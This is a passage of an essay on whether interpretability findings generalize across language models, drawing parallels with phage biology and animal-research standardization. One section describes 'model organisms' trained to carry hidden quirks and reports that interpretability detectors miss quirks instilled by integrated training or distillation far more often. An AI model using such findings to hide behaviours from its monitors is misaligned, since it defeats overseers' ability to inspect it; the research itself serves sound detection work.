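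| Axis | What the two models share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | a component that does the same job | appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | the job appears at a similar point in training | follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | the component sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | the component works with the same kinds of partners | draw on a previous token head in an earlier layer |
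| Configurational | the component occupies the same region of the space of weights or activations | Trott makes no claim |

The relational similarity is partly true by definition, because researchers define the circuit as a previous token head working with an induction head. Timing and position could have differed between models, so agreement on those is better evidence of generality. Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The other axes help describe how far a similarity goes, for example when heads in two models do the same job but form much later in one of them.

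He also suggests why induction heads recur across models. Every language model learns to predict the next token, and an obvious way to do that is to copy what followed the current token the last time it appeared. This operation also works on tokens, the model's own units, rather than on a concept that researchers brought to it. By this reasoning, a circuit for a task that researchers designed, such as IOI, is less likely to recur than the simpler operations it consists of.

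Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines more exactly when two circuits are the same. He ablates each connection, ranks the connections by how much the ablation matters, and counts two circuits as equivalent if their rankings correlate strongly enough. He tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 kinds of sum that differ in the number of digits. At a cutoff of 0.6, the sums fell into about five groups with different circuits. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from those with it second, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percent. Even one model may therefore not have a single circuit for addition. Sun's definition doesn't extend directly to two models, because it requires two rankings of the same connections, and a connection in one model has no obvious counterpart in another.

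### When and where previous token heads form

Trott tried out his framework on about the simplest case available, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. He used the nine new seeds that PolyPythias added to Pythia, at four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which gave him 36 training runs. He tested each run at 16 checkpoints on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head and sentence, he computed the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token:

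R = (a₂,₁ + a₃,₂ + … + aₙ,ₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and aᵢ,ⱼ is the share that position j receives from position i. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. One that spreads its attention evenly over a sentence of 20 tokens scores about 0.14.

Trott then followed the highest score in each model through training. At all four sizes it rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95 percent of the variation. In the larger models, the score rose a little earlier and more steeply, and reached a slightly higher peak. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

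These correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The timing is also coarse. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, but none falls between steps 512 and 1,000, so Trott couldn't have told a rise at step 600 from one at step 900. Still, the heads could have appeared at very different times, since the largest of these models has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. The result also fits the earlier finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, form at around 2.5 billion tokens in other models.

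The heads' position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Position varied even more between models of different sizes, although the strongest heads tended somewhat to be in the middle layers. A researcher can therefore predict fairly well when such a head will appear in a new Pythia run, but has to search for its location. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his study doesn't establish that they contribute the same thing to each model's predictions.

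### Circuits that keep their method and change their heads

Ablation gives more direct evidence on that point. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: IOI, choosing a pronoun to match a name, completing a range of years, and choosing a verb to agree with its subject. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

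Models of different sizes generally learned a task after similar amounts of training, and the heads they needed appeared at about the same time. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads did not keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that function, and the model performed the task about as well as before.

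Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had switched to another method or had only reassigned the work. For IOI, they sorted the heads into functional classes afresh at each checkpoint, largely those that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. They then checked three steps of the circuit, computing for each step

share explained = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all heads that feed this step

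The expected classes' shares generally stayed above 50 percent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 percent for the heads that write the answer. If the model had changed its method, heads outside those classes would have contributed more and the shares would have dropped. The results are good evidence that a circuit's method can stay the same when the particular heads that carry it out change. The evidence is weaker for the earliest step, where a head qualified as an induction or duplicate token head if its score was merely above average, although the researchers also inspected the attention patterns by hand.

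The circuits also differed in some ways. The one in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while those in other sizes did. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The most instructive difference is in the copy suppression heads, which make GPT-2 small slightly worse at IOI but help Pythia, where they mostly suppress the wrong name. Someone who applied the GPT-2 small description to Pythia would have been right that these heads exist and about what they do in general, but wrong about whether they help with this task.

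Tigges and colleagues concluded in 2024 that circuits in small models can be informative about larger ones. They noted that they had studied only tasks that small models can do, and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of methods. Trott has since confirmed the regular timing for many more seeds. Both studies used Pythia, so neither can show whether the regularity is general to language models or specific to Pythia's recipe.

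### Neurons and heads across seeds

Individual components recur across models much less often than methods do. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons (the single units inside the MLPs) across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest possible change, so models that differ in architecture or data should have even less in common.

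For each neuron in the first model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. The best of thousands of candidates will look fairly similar by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they admitted that no cutoff is principled. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.27 percent, met this cutoff. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26 percent, but it was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, which surprised them. An estimate based on GPT-2 small alone would have been more than three times too high for either of the other models.

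The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical texts. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked them through training and found that their share of all neurons rose from just under 5 percent at step 100,000 to nearly 6 percent at step 300,000. It also reports that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The finding about the others needs an independent check before anyone relies on it, because they make up about 94 percent of the neurons.

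These small percentages don't contradict the stable circuits in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several kinds of universality: two networks may produce the same outputs, use the same steps, hold the same information, or contain matching components. Two networks trained to sort lists could use the same algorithm without having any matching neurons. Tigges and colleagues looked for the same steps, while Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching components. Similarly, when SAEs are trained on one model with different seeds, their subspaces recur more reliably than their individual features.

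Attention heads seem to recur more reliably than neurons, but how reliably depends on the layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model, using 50 seeds for each kind with two, four or eight layers and five for each kind built like GPT-2 small. They recorded every head's attention on 100 prompts and found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. A head's stability is the cosine similarity between the two attention patterns, averaged over runs. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the last layer. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts.

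This is a problem for circuit research, because the middle layers are often important. The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, for example, are in layers 7 and 8 of 12. Bali and colleagues also found that in deeper layers the unstable heads mattered more than other heads in the same layer. But part of the dip may come from their measure. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than heads in the middle layers do, so it is easier to find a close match for an early or late head in another run, whether or not the same head has reappeared.

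The training method also had a large effect. Heads were considerably more stable across seeds when Bali and colleagues trained the models with a form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. So circuits may recur across seeds more or less often in one model family than in another that was trained differently.

### A finding that reached two families but not a third

Ortu and colleagues, in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), studied what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They found that a few attention heads determine the outcome, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copying. This held in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, which is about 55 times the size and was trained on different data. One of the heads in GPT-2 small, head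 7 in layer 10, is the one McDougall and colleagues had identified as suppressing copying. Multiplying this head's and one other head's attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated and extended the work. They found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts even without the false statement, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts the model knew. So they built a corrected set for each model, with 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B, and the main results still held in both. In GPT-2 small, the share of true answers rose from 5 to 46 percent.

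Dotsinski and colleagues then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to Pythia-6.9B in size but much newer. The two mechanisms still competed, but the researchers couldn't find a few heads that determined the answer. Switching off the strongest copying head, and separately boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Perhaps more heads are involved in Llama, or perhaps the method for finding them, which reads off a provisional prediction after each layer, doesn't work well there. The researchers could not tell which. Llama also differs from Pythia in its architecture and training data, so one such comparison can't show why the results differed.

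The finding was also narrower within GPT-2 small than it had seemed. Boosting the two heads made the true answer more common than the false one only for prompts about cars, computers and telecommunications, where a product's name often contains its maker, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". For all other subjects, the model still gave the false answer more often. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads. Researchers would do well to test a finding on different prompts in the first model before testing it in a second.

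### Many runs of one model or a few runs of many

A little statistics shows how much evidence such studies can provide. Suppose researchers measure some effect, such as how much a certain kind of head contributes to a task. The effect varies between models, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with standard deviation τ, and between training runs of the same model with standard deviation σ. If they test k models with n runs each, the standard error of the mean, which is the typical distance between their average and the true average over all models, is

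√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Extra runs of the same model shrink only the second term. If, for illustration, τ = 0.20 and σ = 0.10, then with 100 runs of one model the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.0001, so the standard error is 0.20. With 20 runs of each of five models, the first term drops to 0.008 while the second stays the same, and the standard error is 0.09. With one run of each of 100 models, the standard error is 0.02. Researchers who ran one model 100 times would know that model very well, but they would learn hardly more about language models in general than they would from a single run.

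Researchers still need several seeds to estimate σ, but the available studies have had to choose between more seeds and more model families. Trott had nine runs of each model, all in one family, while Dotsinski and colleagues covered three families with one run of each model. Few developers outside research projects like Pythia release several seeds, so researchers who want both have to train the models themselves, as Bali and colleagues did with small models.

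The formula also assumes that the k models are independent, and models from one family are not. Pythia's sizes share their training data, the order of that data and most of their design. If something in the recipe makes an effect unusually large, it probably does so at every size. When every pair of models has correlation ρ, then k models are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Pythia's eight original sizes and a ρ of 0.8, this is 8 / 6.6, or about 1.2. Adding more sizes hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. With the same τ as before, and leaving aside the variation between runs, the standard error is 0.18 for eight related models and 0.07 for eight independent ones. Four sizes of Pythia and four of an unrelated family would count as about 2.4 models, twice as many as eight sizes of Pythia, for the same amount of work.

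Nobody has measured ρ for circuits, and 0.8 is only an illustration. Researchers can't measure it from inside one family, because the spread they would see among the Pythia sizes, about τ√(1 − ρ) or 0.09 in this example, is the same as if the sizes were independent and τ were only 0.09. The close agreement among Pythia models found by Tigges and colleagues and by Trott could therefore mean that language models in general are alike in these respects, or only that the Pythia models are. For the timing of induction heads, the results of Olsson and colleagues from other models support the more general explanation. For the IOI circuit, the only comparison so far is with GPT-2 small, where the classes of heads were much the same but the copy suppression heads had the opposite effect on the task.

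The correlation among Pythia models makes them a poor sample of language models, but it isn't a fault, because it also lets researchers attribute a difference between two sizes to size. In the example, background variation would blur a comparison of two independent models by about 0.28, but a comparison of two Pythia models by only 0.13.

### Seven phages, about four kinds

The T phages were related as well. Two of their four antibody groups have more than one member (T2, T4 and T6 in one, T3 and T7 in the other), and later work on their DNA supports both groups. Lin, Lo and colleagues (2012) report in *A T3 and T7 Recombinant Phage Acquires Efficient Adsorption* that T3 and T7 have genomes of 38,208 and 39,937 base pairs, with similar sequences along their whole length. One of the proteins that pack DNA into the head is 93 percent identical in the two phages, and the outer part of the tail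 fibre is 77 percent identical. Lin and colleagues also found that the DNA of a stock called T7M, supposedly a strain of T7, matched that of T3.

Suppose that phages in the same group have a correlation of 0.8 for some property, and phages in different groups have none. A plain average over all seven is then as informative as an average over about 3.7 independent phages, because it counts T2, T4 and T6 separately although they belong to one group. Averaging within each group first raises this to about 4.2. Zero correlation between groups is a generous assumption, since all seven phages kill the same host strain, so four is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Even so, the T phages were more varied than the eight sizes of Pythia would be if those had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, although Delbrück hadn't chosen the phages for variety. The field lost much of that variety when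 it concentrated on T4.

Close relatives can also differ sharply in some properties. On DH5α, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, T3 makes 57 percent as many plaques as it does on a fully susceptible strain, while T7 makes less than a millionth as many. The two phages' enzymes for copying DNA into RNA are similar, but neither works efficiently on the other phage's DNA. A biologist who had mapped T3's genes could have predicted their rough arrangement in T7, but she would have been badly wrong about which bacteria T7 can grow in. So ρ for a pair of phages or models depends on which property researchers measure. For example, Pythia training runs with different seeds form previous token heads at about the same point in training, but in different layers.

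### Which population?

A more basic objection to this arithmetic is that the standard error applies to a random sample from a population, and nobody has defined the population of language models. Trott concedes this and thinks the problem is worse than it first appears, because companies and research groups built the existing models for their own purposes, so they are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. The value of τ also depends on which models count. It is presumably smaller for transformers with under a billion parameters trained on English web text than for every language model anyone has built.

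One answer is to narrow the population. Researchers who care about a few widely used chat models can test each one instead of sampling. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, whom Trott quotes, described this as the fallback if circuits turn out not to be universal. Researchers would study a few models of particular importance "and hope they stop changing every year". Automated tools for finding circuits make this more practical. Trott replies that researchers with thousands of such circuits would still need a way to describe how the models resemble each other, and would still want to know why they do.

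His own proposal is to learn which design choices produce which mechanisms. For instance, if weight decay makes attention heads more stable in GPT-style models, researchers can predict the same effect in another model family and train a few models to test it. After enough successful predictions, they could use a new model's design to predict its mechanisms, without treating the model as a random draw from a population.

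Phage biologists relied on reasons of this kind more than on sampling. A phage depends on its host cell's machinery to make proteins. So when Crick and his colleagues worked out that T4's genes are read in groups of three, they also learned how *E. coli* reads its own genes, and this would have been true even if T4 were a very unusual phage. They had no similar reason to expect the details of T4's tail assembly to hold in T7, which has a very short tail. For language models, the nearest thing to shared machinery is the task of predicting the next token, and induction heads are the clearest example of a mechanism that this task explains. Researchers don't have such an explanation for most circuits, so they can only find out whether a circuit generalizes by testing it in other models, preferably ones with different makers and training data.

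## Monoculture: what is missed when a field studies few objects

A field becomes a monoculture when it studies so few objects that researchers mistake the peculiarities of those objects for general facts. This differs from standardization, which means fixing experimental conditions. If twenty laboratories studied twenty unrelated phages, all on strain B, in the same broth and at 37 °C, their work would be standardized but still cover varied objects. If they all studied T4, each in its own broth and at its own temperature, they would have a monoculture and couldn't properly compare their results.

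The MIB benchmark is a small example of standardizing a method while varying the objects studied. It applies one kind of ablation to language models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta. Mueller and colleagues chose these models to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities. They included Qwen-2.5 even though few interpretability researchers had studied it.

### How concentrated the research is

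The best count of which models get studied comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 articles on how transformers handle sentence structure and recorded 3,074 separate results. Thirty percent of the results concern a single model, BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT and its variants account for 58 percent, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) account for 62 percent.

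Although this research concentrated on BERT, it was not standardized. Only 42 of the studies used a benchmark, and the 140 that looked at internal mechanisms used more than 80 methods between them. Graichen and colleagues think BERT became dominant because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions. They also see researchers moving towards a broader choice of models.

There seems to be no comparable count for GPT-2 or Pythia across interpretability research. The closest is a survey in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which took 184 papers from a review of the field and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open model each one studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that score below 40 percent, although much better open models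 existed by then. This fits with heavy use of GPT-2 and Pythia, but the figure would be the same if the papers had studied a hundred different weak models. Some of the scores are also estimates based on similar models.

*Modelpedia* (2026) shows a different pattern. A language model extracted its 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Most of the findings about language models concern the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, and many of those about GPT concern closed models whose weights outsiders can't examine. But the catalogue covers every kind of research on how models behave, and its makers searched only the 15 percent or so of papers they ranked most relevant, so it is weak evidence of how often people who study circuits and features use GPT-2 small.

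Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 small. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) relies on four circuits that earlier researchers had described in trained models, three of them in GPT-2 small. *Shaped SAEs*, from the same month, tests a new kind of SAE on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

Gemma 2 2B may be heading for a similar position, because existing tools attract new work. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, all starting from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It used that model partly because it is quick to work with and partly because Gemma Scope and a circuit-tracing tool already supported it. Tools can also influence which layers people study. In GPT-2 small, *Shaped SAEs* covers layers 7 and 8 and matches its SAEs to public ones there. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, it could compare its SAEs with Gemma Scope's but not with SAEBench's,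 because nobody had trained SAEBench SAEs for that layer. These choices are sensible for a single paper, since a new method needs something to compare it with.

### Phenomena that the object cannot show

The seven T phages all kill the cells they infect, so even more careful study of them could not have revealed lysogeny, the state in which a phage lies dormant in a bacterium and passes to its descendants. Lederberg and Lederberg (1953), in *Genetic Studies of Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli*, noted that recent work on *E. coli* phages had dealt with viruses that promptly burst their hosts. They had found the dormant phage λ in practically all cultures of K-12, another laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Biologists had kept K-12 for over 25 years, and had studied its genetics closely since 1944, without suspecting that it carried a phage. A dormant phage becomes noticeable only when it kills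 bacteria of a sensitive strain, and sensitive strains were rare. The Lederbergs noticed λ because two of their mutants had become sensitive to it, which made certain mixtures of bacteria seem contaminated with phage. The phage agreement was at most part of the reason for the delay, since geneticists who worked on K-12 itself had missed λ too, others had studied lysogeny in staphylococci as early as 1936, and Delbrück was working on λ by 1951.

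GPT-2 small has similar gaps. It isn't a chat model, so researchers can't use it to study refusals. They also can't use it to study how a model works through a long problem, because it processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time and fails even the simple arithmetic in MIB.

Anyone who tries the model will notice these gaps. It is harder to notice when GPT-2 small does a task in an unusual way. Mueller and colleagues warn that it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models, which are more capable and have learned from more data. A researcher who studies only GPT-2 small would not detect the difference, because the circuit would pass all the usual tests.

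Less obviously, studies of BERT can't show how a left-to-right model processes a sentence whose structure only becomes clear at the end, because BERT reads the whole sentence at once. Of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59 percent covered only models that read in both directions, like BERT, 28 percent covered only left-to-right models, and 13 percent compared the two. Only the comparisons could show directly whether a finding depends on the type of model.

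### Methods that suit one model

Researchers usually develop a method on a model they know well and keep the version that works best there. If everyone uses the same model, the field may come to prefer methods that happen to suit that model.

Transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, are a possible example. To compare them with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, researchers put each tool's version of that output back into the model and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did better than SAEs in GPT-2 small. Later that year, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the opposite for Gemma 2 2B in the *Gemma Scope* paper. At the same number of active features, their transcoders raised the model's loss more than their SAEs did.

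Lieberum and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why transcoders compared less well with SAEs in their tests than in those of Dunefsky and colleagues. Transcoders may not work as well as SAEs in larger or more modern models, such as Gemma 2, whose MLPs have a gating step that GPT-2's lack. The newer design that Google used, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders. Other differences in training may have favoured SAEs, since Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and took no steps to prevent features from becoming permanently inactive. Or one of the two teams may have made a programming error.

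Only the first of these would mean that the earlier result was peculiar to GPT-2 small. To find out, someone would have to train both tools on both models with the same recipe. But in all four cases, a researcher choosing a tool should know that the ranking from GPT-2 small didn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't make transcoders a bad choice in general, since the test measures only the damage to the model's predictions, and Google later included them in Gemma Scope 2.

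### Models trained to have a quirk

A field can also mistake a side effect of how its objects were made for a general fact. The clearest evidence concerns "model organisms", a term that AI safety researchers borrowed from biology but use differently. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse, that many laboratories study as a stand-in for others. In AI safety, it is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show some odd or undesirable behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden objective. Because they know what the behaviour is, they can check whether an interpretability method uncovers it. GPT-2 small is a reference model but not a model organism in this sense, because nobody deliberately trained it to show such a behaviour.

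Researchers usually make these models by further training a finished chat model on a narrow set of texts about the behaviour. Interpretability methods have often worked well on these models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success depends on how the models are made.

They chose three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context. They trained each quirk into two small models, OLMo2-1B and the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, by several methods:

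- **Transcripts.** The model learns from chats in which the assistant shows the quirk.
- **Documents.** The model learns from invented articles, advertisements and the like that contain the quirk.
- **Preferences.** The model learns from pairs of answers, of which the one with the quirk is marked as better.
- **Integrated training.** The researchers alter some of the preference data that OLMo's developers originally used and repeat that stage of its training, so the quirk arises during ordinary training instead of afterwards.

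They used each of the first three methods with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven versions of each quirk. Repeats and extra variants brought the total to 61 models. They also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of a model with the quirk. Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all models given the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. Nearly all the directly trained models came within six percentage points of the integrated one. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14 percent of answers on average. Differences in how easily a method finds the quirk should therefore mostly reflect how the researchers instilled it.

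They tried four methods of finding the quirks. The main one was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which didn't know the quirk, tried to guess it from those answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct guesses.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1 |
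| Integrated training only | 10.8 |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3 |
| Distillation, teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9 |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distillation, teacher trained on preferences afterwards | 6.0 |
| Distillation, teacher with integrated training | 4.8 |

The same kind of quirk, at about the same strength, was several times harder to find in some models than in others. Integrated training is probably closest to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in a real system, and it produced some of the least transparent models. Someone who tested activation oracles only on models made in the usual way would have greatly overestimated them. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the usual training texts are stylistically unnatural and leave traces that make the quirk easy to find. Students learn from their teacher's ordinary answers, so they don't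 acquire these traces.

No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect. The ranking changed with the quirk, the detection method and sometimes the base model. Changing only the source of the training data made the submarine quirk harder to find. Adding unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although earlier researchers had found that it reliably hid a quirk. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the large differences. However, the researchers had the resources to check this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find in most versions anyway.

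The study also has a monoculture problem, since both base models have about a billion parameters and all three quirks are harmless. Nobody knows yet whether a larger model's tendency to deceive would behave the same way. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful with large collections of similar models. The 720 models in *Pando* follow different rules and explain their decisions differently, but they share a base model and a fine-tuning method. Averages over so many models will be precise, but an interpretability method could still do much better or worse on models made another way.

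### The standardization fallacy

Biologists who work with animals have argued about a closely related problem for decades. Textbooks on laboratory animals recommend standardizing the animals and their housing to make results precise and reproducible. In 2000 Hanno Würbel, who studied animal behaviour in Zurich, called this the standardization fallacy. An animal's response to a treatment depends on its genes and its surroundings together, so a result from one strictly controlled setting may be true only in that setting.

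In *Housing matters*, a 2002 conference paper, Würbel mentions studies in which switching off a gene changed the behaviour of mice from standard cages but not of mice from more stimulating ones. He also argues that the standard cage is abnormal. Mice raised in bare cages develop repetitive movements, which he considers a symptom of impaired brain function. Laboratories that all used such cages could compare their results very well, but those results would come from unhealthy mice.

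Standardizing an experimental condition does no harm if the condition has little influence on the result, or if researchers repeat the work with it fixed at several different values. If the whole field fixes an influential condition at a single value, researchers can mistake results peculiar to that value for general facts. The phage workers' standard host, strain B, was such a condition. Benzer's rII mutants grow on it, and he discovered their defect only by trying a second host.

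Strict standardization doesn't always make laboratories agree, either. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), Crabbe and colleagues ran six behavioural tests on the same strains of mice in three laboratories, using the same apparatus and protocols and carefully matching many other conditions. The laboratories still got systematically different results, and on some tests the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

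Voelkl, Vogt, Würbel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated how inaccurate single-laboratory studies can be. They started with 50 published studies of whether cooling limits brain damage after a stroke in rodents. Cooling reduced the damaged volume by 47.8 percent on average, which they treated as the true effect. To simulate a single-laboratory study, they picked one of the 50 at random and drew 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from a distribution with that study's mean and spread. They then calculated the effect and its 95 percent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true effect 95 times out of 100. They repeated this 100,000 times, then did the same with the 24 animals divided among two, three or four laboratories.

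| Laboratories | Intervals that contain the true effect | Studies that find no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

The single-laboratory studies were large enough to detect that cooling works, but more than half of them reported uncertainty intervals that missed the true size of the effect. Adding a second laboratory brought the largest improvement. The proportion of accurate intervals also rose with the number of laboratories for 12 other treatments, which brought the total to 440 studies.

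Adding animals in one laboratory made the intervals less accurate. Suppose that cooling reduces the damage by 30 percent in one laboratory's mice and by 45 percent on average over all laboratories. A small study there might give 30 percent, plus or minus 20 percentage points, which includes the average. With four times as many animals, the range shrinks to plus or minus 10 points and no longer includes the average, because the extra animals only make the estimate of that laboratory's own effect more precise. The standard-error formula for several models and runs implies the same problem for someone who runs thousands more prompts through GPT-2 small to learn about language models.

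The percentages in the table depend on some generous assumptions. The "true" effect is only the average of the published studies, which may be biased. *Reproducible preclinical research*, a commentary in the same journal issue, points out that these studies were independent and so differed in strain, age and housing. "Laboratory" in the table therefore stands for many differences at once. Part of the improvement comes from wider intervals, which Voelkl and colleagues defend as accurately reflecting the uncertainty. In studies with only 12 animals in total, spreading the animals over three laboratories raised the share of missed effects from 30 to 36 percent.

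Deliberate variety has worked less well in real experiments than in this simulation. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had laboratories vary the age of their mice and the furnishing of the cages. This tended to make results more reproducible, but the effect was too weak to offset the large differences between laboratories. In a later experiment, *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, six laboratories tested either mice from one breeding site or a mixture from five. The mixture didn't bring the laboratories' results closer together, most likely because the breeding site had little effect on the 14 things they measured.

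Variety therefore helps only if researchers vary something that matters, and they may not know in advance what that is. In "The Model Organism Lottery", varying the order of the training data would have been like varying the breeding site, whereas varying the training method changed the results a great deal. A field trying to avoid a monoculture could waste a lot of effort on the wrong kind of variety, for example by collecting more seeds when it needs models trained differently.

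### Starting narrow and widening later

One argument for a narrow start is that a new field has to learn something in depth before it can compare anything. A field also has trouble when its researchers study many objects but share none. Phage research had this problem in Delbrück's time and has recently had it again. Maffei, Shaidullina and colleagues (2021) report in *Systematic exploration of Escherichia coli phage–host interactions with the BASEL phage collection* that many researchers now use newly isolated phages that they describe poorly, study only a few times and keep in their own laboratory. Biologists had published more than 15,000 distinct phage genomes by then, but they had hardly any information on how most of those phages behave.

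The T phages also turned out to be more typical than they might have been. Nearly all the phages that biologists isolate from sewage, rivers or patients and that burst *E. coli* belong to five major groups. One of these groups includes relatives of T2, T4 and T6, another includes relatives of T5, and a third includes relatives of T1. Relatives of T3 and T7 also turn up, but less often. This was largely luck, and because of it the early focus on T phages missed less than it could have, at least among phages that always kill their host.

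Maffei and colleagues set out to widen the old set while keeping its advantages. They isolated hundreds of phages, mostly from sewage, on a strain of K-12 without the known defences that might keep some phages out. They sequenced the DNA of about 120 and discarded close relatives, which left 68 new phages. They included fewer phages from common groups, such as the relatives of T4, than a proportional sample of natural phages would, and as many as possible from rare groups. The collection therefore covers more kinds than a proportional sample of the same size. The phages are numbered Bas01 to Bas68, and other laboratories can obtain them.

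The researchers then ran the same tests on all 68 phages and ten classical ones: T2 to T7, another well-studied phage called N4, and three mutants that can only kill, derived from λ and two other phages that normally lie dormant. They determined which structures on the bacterium each phage needs to get in, how well it withstands 11 bacterial defence systems, and which disease-causing strains it can infect. Because the classical phages went through the same tests, biologists can relate decades of work on T4 or T7 to the new phages. The additional variety was useful because, of the 13 new relatives of T1, eleven enter through one of four known surface proteins, but two seem to use a protein that nobody had identified as an entrance for this family.

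Like the T phages in 1944, the BASEL collection is unsuitable for studying lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant in its host. All 68 new phages always kill their host, and Maffei and colleagues used mutants of λ that can no longer lie dormant. Every phage in the collection also has a tail and grows on K-12. Within these limits, the collection is much more varied than the T phages.

Interpretability researchers could widen their set similarly by running new models through the same tests as GPT-2 small. This would take more resources than it took the phage workers, because a new model is of limited use until someone has trained SAEs for it, and the largest models need several machines just to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly addressed this with NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models running and lets researchers send in experiments on the models' internal activations. Trott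 thinks a proper range of models will probably require large-scale coordination between institutions, and he wants more open models trained under controlled conditions. A shared service would help with the cost of running such models, but its operators would still have to decide which ones to host.

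## Obsolescence: phages that last and models that are replaced

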